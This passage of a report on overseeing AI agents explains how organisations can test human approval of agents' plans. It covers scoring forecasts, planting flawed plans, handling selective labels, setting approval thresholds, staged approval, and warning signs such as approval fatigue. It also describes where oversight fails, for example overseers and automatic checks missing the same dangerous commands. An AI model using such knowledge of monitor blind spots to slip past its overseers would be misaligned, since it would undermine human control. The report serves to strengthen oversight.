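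Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favour their own ideas. Models' forecasts for their own ideas were only 0.01 points higher than expected from other models' forecasts for the same ideas, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.08. But the test compares models with one another, so it can't detect a mistake they all make. In the dog-breed task, for example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it, Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 all expected to lower the score, but the score rose by a full point.

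Using different models helps somewhat. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, when seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. Panels drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones, while in the mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may still make some of the same mistakes.

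If the forecaster may miss the same problems as the planner, trial runs are the most dependable of the three aids, provided that someone other than the planner decides what to measure. The billing script will fail when the developer renames the column, whether or not any model predicted it. A critic's objection is still useful if the overseer can confirm it, but a critic that finds nothing wrong provides little reassurance. A low forecast is a good reason to look at the plan again, but a high one may only repeat the planner's mistake.

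## Testing an approval step and deciding how far to rely on it

How much an overseer adds depends on the overseer and the plans, so an organisation that approves AI plans has to test its own approval step.

### Recording and scoring forecasts

Before the agent starts work, the overseer should write down the plan's chance of success, the expected result and the main worry. For the blogging site's migration, the entry might be:

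- Chance of success: 80%
- Expected result: readers see the same posts as before, and the site is down for less than ten minutes
- Main worry: a program outside the website still reads the old column

Overseers should also make entries for plans they reject. They should write each entry before seeing any AI forecast, because otherwise nobody can tell later what the person's judgment added to the forecast.

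The organisation also has to decide in advance how the outcome will be tested, who will test it and when. For example, a month after the last step, a developer who had no part in the approval might compare the published posts with an earlier copy and check that the bills went out. If people choose the test after they know the result, they can call almost anything a success. The record should include any departures from the plan, since a failure that follows a departure is weaker evidence against the overseer.

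The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecasts and results, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Here is an example with five plans:

| Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Success | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | Success | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | Failure | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | Success | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | Failure | 0.09 |

The average is 0.188, and a perfect score is 0. Giving every plan a 60% chance, the share that succeeded, would have scored 0.24. This overseer did better, though five plans are far too few to rule out luck.

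If a plan's real chance of success is *p* and the overseer forecasts *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is due to chance, and no overseer can reduce it. The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so overseers get the best expected score by writing down what they believe.

An overseer can rank plans correctly and still score badly. The optimistic overseer in the first section, whose estimates were all 20 points too high, has a Brier score of 0.273, worse than the 0.24 from forecasting 60% for every plan. Subtracting 20 points from each of the overseer's forecasts improves the score to 0.233. An organisation should therefore try correcting an overseer's forecasts before deciding they are useless.

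A single result is also weak evidence of whether a judgement was good. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that outcomes depend partly on events outside the decision maker's control. One in ten plans with a true 90% chance of success will fail, and an organisation that blames overseers for these failures will teach them to reject good plans.

The recorded worries can help explain a poor score. If plans fail for reasons the overseer listed, the overseer sees the risks but underrates them, and lowering the forecasts will help. If plans fail for reasons nobody listed, the overseer probably needs more information about the system.

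### Finding out about rejected plans

Overseer B in the first section approved 67 of 100 plans, and 51 of those succeeded. In real use, the organisation would not know how the other 33 would have turned out. If all 33 would have failed, B approved every good plan and 16 of the 49 bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. If all 33 would have succeeded, B approved 51 of the 84 good plans and every bad one. The ratio is then 0.6, which means the plans B approved were less likely to succeed than the full set. The success rate among approved plans is 76% in both cases.

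This is the problem of *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when only selected patients get the definitive test.

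The most direct remedy is to run a random sample of rejected plans whose failure would do little harm. Suppose the organisation runs 11 of B's 33 rejected plans and three succeed. The 95% interval for the success rate among rejected plans is then about 10% to 57%. If we treat the figures for approved plans as exact, B's likelihood ratio is between about 1.4 and 2.7. Eleven runs are therefore enough to show that B's approval probably carries some information about whether a plan will succeed.

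The sample of rejected plans has to be random, because people who choose which ones to try will pick the promising ones. Insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims have a similar problem. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that they can learn the wrong signs of fraud, and recommends also investigating some claims at random. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) compares several ways of approving cases that a model would reject and suggests that uniform random selection may be the best general choice.

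The organisation can run rejected high-risk plans in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, to check whether the overseer was right to reject them, since a sample of low-risk plans can't show this.

Another remedy is to plant plans with known flaws among the real ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving reviewers harmless but wrong proposals and blocking any they approve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also suggests reusing old cases. Experts first work out the right answer to each with plenty of time, and the organisation then checks how often overseers find it under their normal workload.

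Planted plans give exact figures for the flaws someone thought to plant, but an overseer may still miss other kinds. The organisation should also include plans it knows to be sound, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every planted flaw, and only the sound plans would reveal the problem.

Having a model predict how rejected plans would have turned out may help only modestly. Lenders have tried this with rejected loan applicants, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that it had only modest potential to improve credit scoring. Correcting the evaluation for the missing outcomes was more promising. The paper estimated that profit would improve by about 8% if lenders used the corrected figures to decide how many applicants to accept.

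An organisation can compare two approval procedures without running any rejected plans. For example, it could randomly assign 100 plans to overseers working alone and another 100 to overseers with an AI critic.

| | Approved plans that succeeded | Approved plans that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers alone | 51 | 16 |
| Overseers with a critic | 50 | 10 |

Random assignment makes the two sets of plans equally good on average. If these differences aren't due to luck, the critic stopped six bad plans and one good one. The critic is then worth using if a failure does more than a sixth as much harm as a success does good. But with only 100 plans in each group, luck could easily explain the differences.

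Ben-Michael and colleagues proved the result behind this method, and D'Amour (2025) explains it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The result assumes that a plan's outcome doesn't depend on who approved it. If the critic also leads overseers to rewrite plans, the trial measures the whole procedure, not just the overseers' judgement. The method can also give only a range for how accurate an AI would be if it replaced the overseers, because the AI would approve some plans that people rejected.

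### Range restriction and sample size

Running only the best-rated plans also makes ratings look less accurate than they are, an effect called *range restriction*. Let ρ be the correlation between ratings and outcomes across all plans, and *u* the standard deviation of ratings among the plans that ran, divided by the standard deviation among all plans. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the plans that ran is

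$$r=\frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}$$

If ratings follow a bell curve, *u* is 0.60 when the organisation runs only the top-rated half of plans and 0.47 when it runs only the top fifth. A true correlation of 0.50 then appears as 0.33 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

To undo the effect, the organisation can solve the formula for ρ:

$$\rho=\frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2/u^2}}$$

Le and Schmidt (2006) describe this correction, called Thorndike Case II, as by far the most widely used. It is appropriate when the rating alone decides which plans run. Brown, Oswald and Converse note in *Correlation Adjustment Equations* that correcting a correlation reduces its bias but increases its standard error. Experts can also misapply such corrections. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe flaws in earlier corrections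 for hiring tests, and their revised estimates often differ greatly from the earlier ones. An organisation should therefore report both the raw and the corrected figures.

In the grant reviews analysed by Fang and colleagues, scores in the top fifth had a correlation of about 0.1 with productivity. The correction formula doubles this to about 0.2 for all applications, which is still weak, if the unfunded ones would have followed the same pattern.

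The number of plans an organisation needs depends on the correlation it hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, it needs about

$$n=3+\left(\frac{2.80}{z}\right)^2$$

where *z* is the same transformation of the correlation as in the intervals for the execution study.

For a correlation of 0.30, *z* is 0.31 and *n* is about 85. With 24 executed AI ideas, the study by Si and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least about 0.55.

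Range restriction raises the number further. If the true correlation is 0.50, the organisation needs the following:

| Which plans run | Correlation among them | Plans needed |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all plans | 0.50 | 29 |
| The top half | 0.33 | 71 |
| The top fifth | 0.26 | 114 |

For the last row, overseers also need to rate about 570 plans, since only one plan in five is run. Running a few randomly chosen rejected plans is often easier than waiting for that many.

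### The approval threshold

If success brings a benefit *B*, failure causes a loss *L* and the chance of success is *p*, running a plan gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive above the threshold from the first section:

$$p>\frac{L}{B+L}$$

In terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*) must be greater than *L*/*B*.

If a plan's failure would do nine times as much harm as its success would do good, it needs a 90% chance of success, or odds of 9 to 1, to break even. If 70% of the agent's plans succeed, the odds before review are 70/30, or about 2.33. Approval by an overseer with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 4.67, or an 82% chance of success. Each approved plan would lose, on average, about 0.76 times the benefit of a success.

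If a second overseer is equally good and makes independent errors, a second approval doubles the odds of success again, to 9.33. The chance of success is then 90.3%, just above the threshold, but the average gain is only about 3% of the benefit. If the base rate were 68% instead of 70%, the chance of success would be below the threshold even with both approvals. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good plans. If each overseer approves 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, only 64% of good plans get both approvals.

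A second overseer adds less when it shares the first one's errors. Suppose it repeats the first overseer's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise. It then approves 90% of the good plans that the first overseer approved and 70% of the bad ones. The odds that a plan approved by both is good rise only to 6 to 1, or 86%. Even if the second overseer copied just one verdict in 20, the chance would be 89.8%, slightly too low.

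Anthropic's test with planted commands provides evidence that people and automatic checks make some of the same errors. The company ran its automatic check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The check missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and software.

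Reducing the loss is often easier than finding a better overseer. If a backup cuts the loss from nine times the benefit to four times, the required chance of success falls from 90% to 80%, and the first overseer's approval is enough.

### Which plans need more than approval

The likelihood ratio an approval step needs is the required odds divided by the odds before review. The table assumes that 70% of plans succeed.

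| Loss compared with benefit | Required chance of success | Required likelihood ratio | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.4 | Run without individual approval, with spot checks |
| 3 times | 75% | 1.3 | Approval is enough |
| 9 times | 90% | 3.9 | Approval plus a trial or later stages |
| 99 times | 99% | 42 | Approval plus a very informative trial |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 428 | Don't run unless someone can reduce the loss |

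Overseers would have to be almost perfect to meet the requirements in the last two rows. Even an overseer who approves every good plan must approve at most 2.4% of bad ones to reach a likelihood ratio of 42. To show this with 95% confidence, the organisation would have to plant about 127 flawed plans, and the overseer would have to catch them all. For a ratio of 428, it would have to plant almost 1,300. No ordinary approval step can provide such evidence, so approval alone can't justify carrying out these plans.

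In *staged approval*, the overseer approves only the steps up to the next checkpoint, then decides again after seeing the results. For the migration, the overseer could approve the five reversible steps and the month-long renaming test, then decide about the deletion afterwards.

Suppose 95% of good migrations and 25% of bad ones get through that month without an error. A clean month then has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, which raises the chance of success from 82% to about 95%, enough to justify the deletion. Suppose a failure during the month does as much harm as a success does good, and a failure after the deletion does nine times as much. If false alarms do no harm, staging turns an average loss of 0.76 times the benefit of a success into an average gain of about 0.25 times that benefit. Most of the improvement comes from catching bad plans while they are still easy to undo.

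Singapore's government gives similar advice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also suggests letting people edit complex plans before the agent starts, and asking for a written reason when the risk is high. The framework first appeared in January 2026, and an update in May added case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

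One of them describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of request to its own IT help desk by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent acts, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing failed connections between programs | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
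| 10% | Security changes | The agent does not act |

IMDA doesn't report how often the engineers' approvals were right, so the case shows that an organisation can sort its work this way, but not whether Dayos chose the right boundaries. A company that records forecasts and outcomes could set the boundaries from its own figures and move a type of plan across them when the figures change.

### Signs that an approval step is failing

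Near-universal approval is the easiest warning sign to notice. Suppose 30 of every 100 plans would fail and the overseer approves 98. At least 28 of the bad plans then pass, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.07. But if only two plans in 100 would fail, an overseer who approves 98 may be making no mistakes.

Falling review times are another warning sign, because overseers may have stopped reading. IMDA recommends tracking response times along with how often people reject or change what an agent proposes. But overseers also get faster as they learn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Overseers who review faster and still catch planted flaws are probably working more efficiently.

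The clearest sign of a weak approval step is that its ratings don't predict results, but this takes the longest to detect. If 85 plans have run and the correlation is zero, the 95% interval still extends up to 0.21. If those plans were only the top-rated half, the true correlation across all plans could be as high as 0.34. Planting flaws in plans gives an earlier warning. An overseer who misses 15 out of 20 planted flaws isn't providing much protection, whatever the correlation turns out to be.

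Organisations should decide in advance what they will do when these signs appear. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the work exceeds that limit, they recommend slowing the agents, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers. Given how approval fatigue develops, this makes more sense than telling tired overseers to be more careful. Hsu and colleagues say that if approval has become a formality, the organisation should treat the agent as more independent than the official policy describes.

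A good test result can also go out of date. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some of the work to people so they keep those skills. A new model may also make mistakes that overseers haven't learned to spot. An organisation should therefore repeat the planted-flaw test regularly and after every change of model, with new flaws taken from the agent's recent failures.
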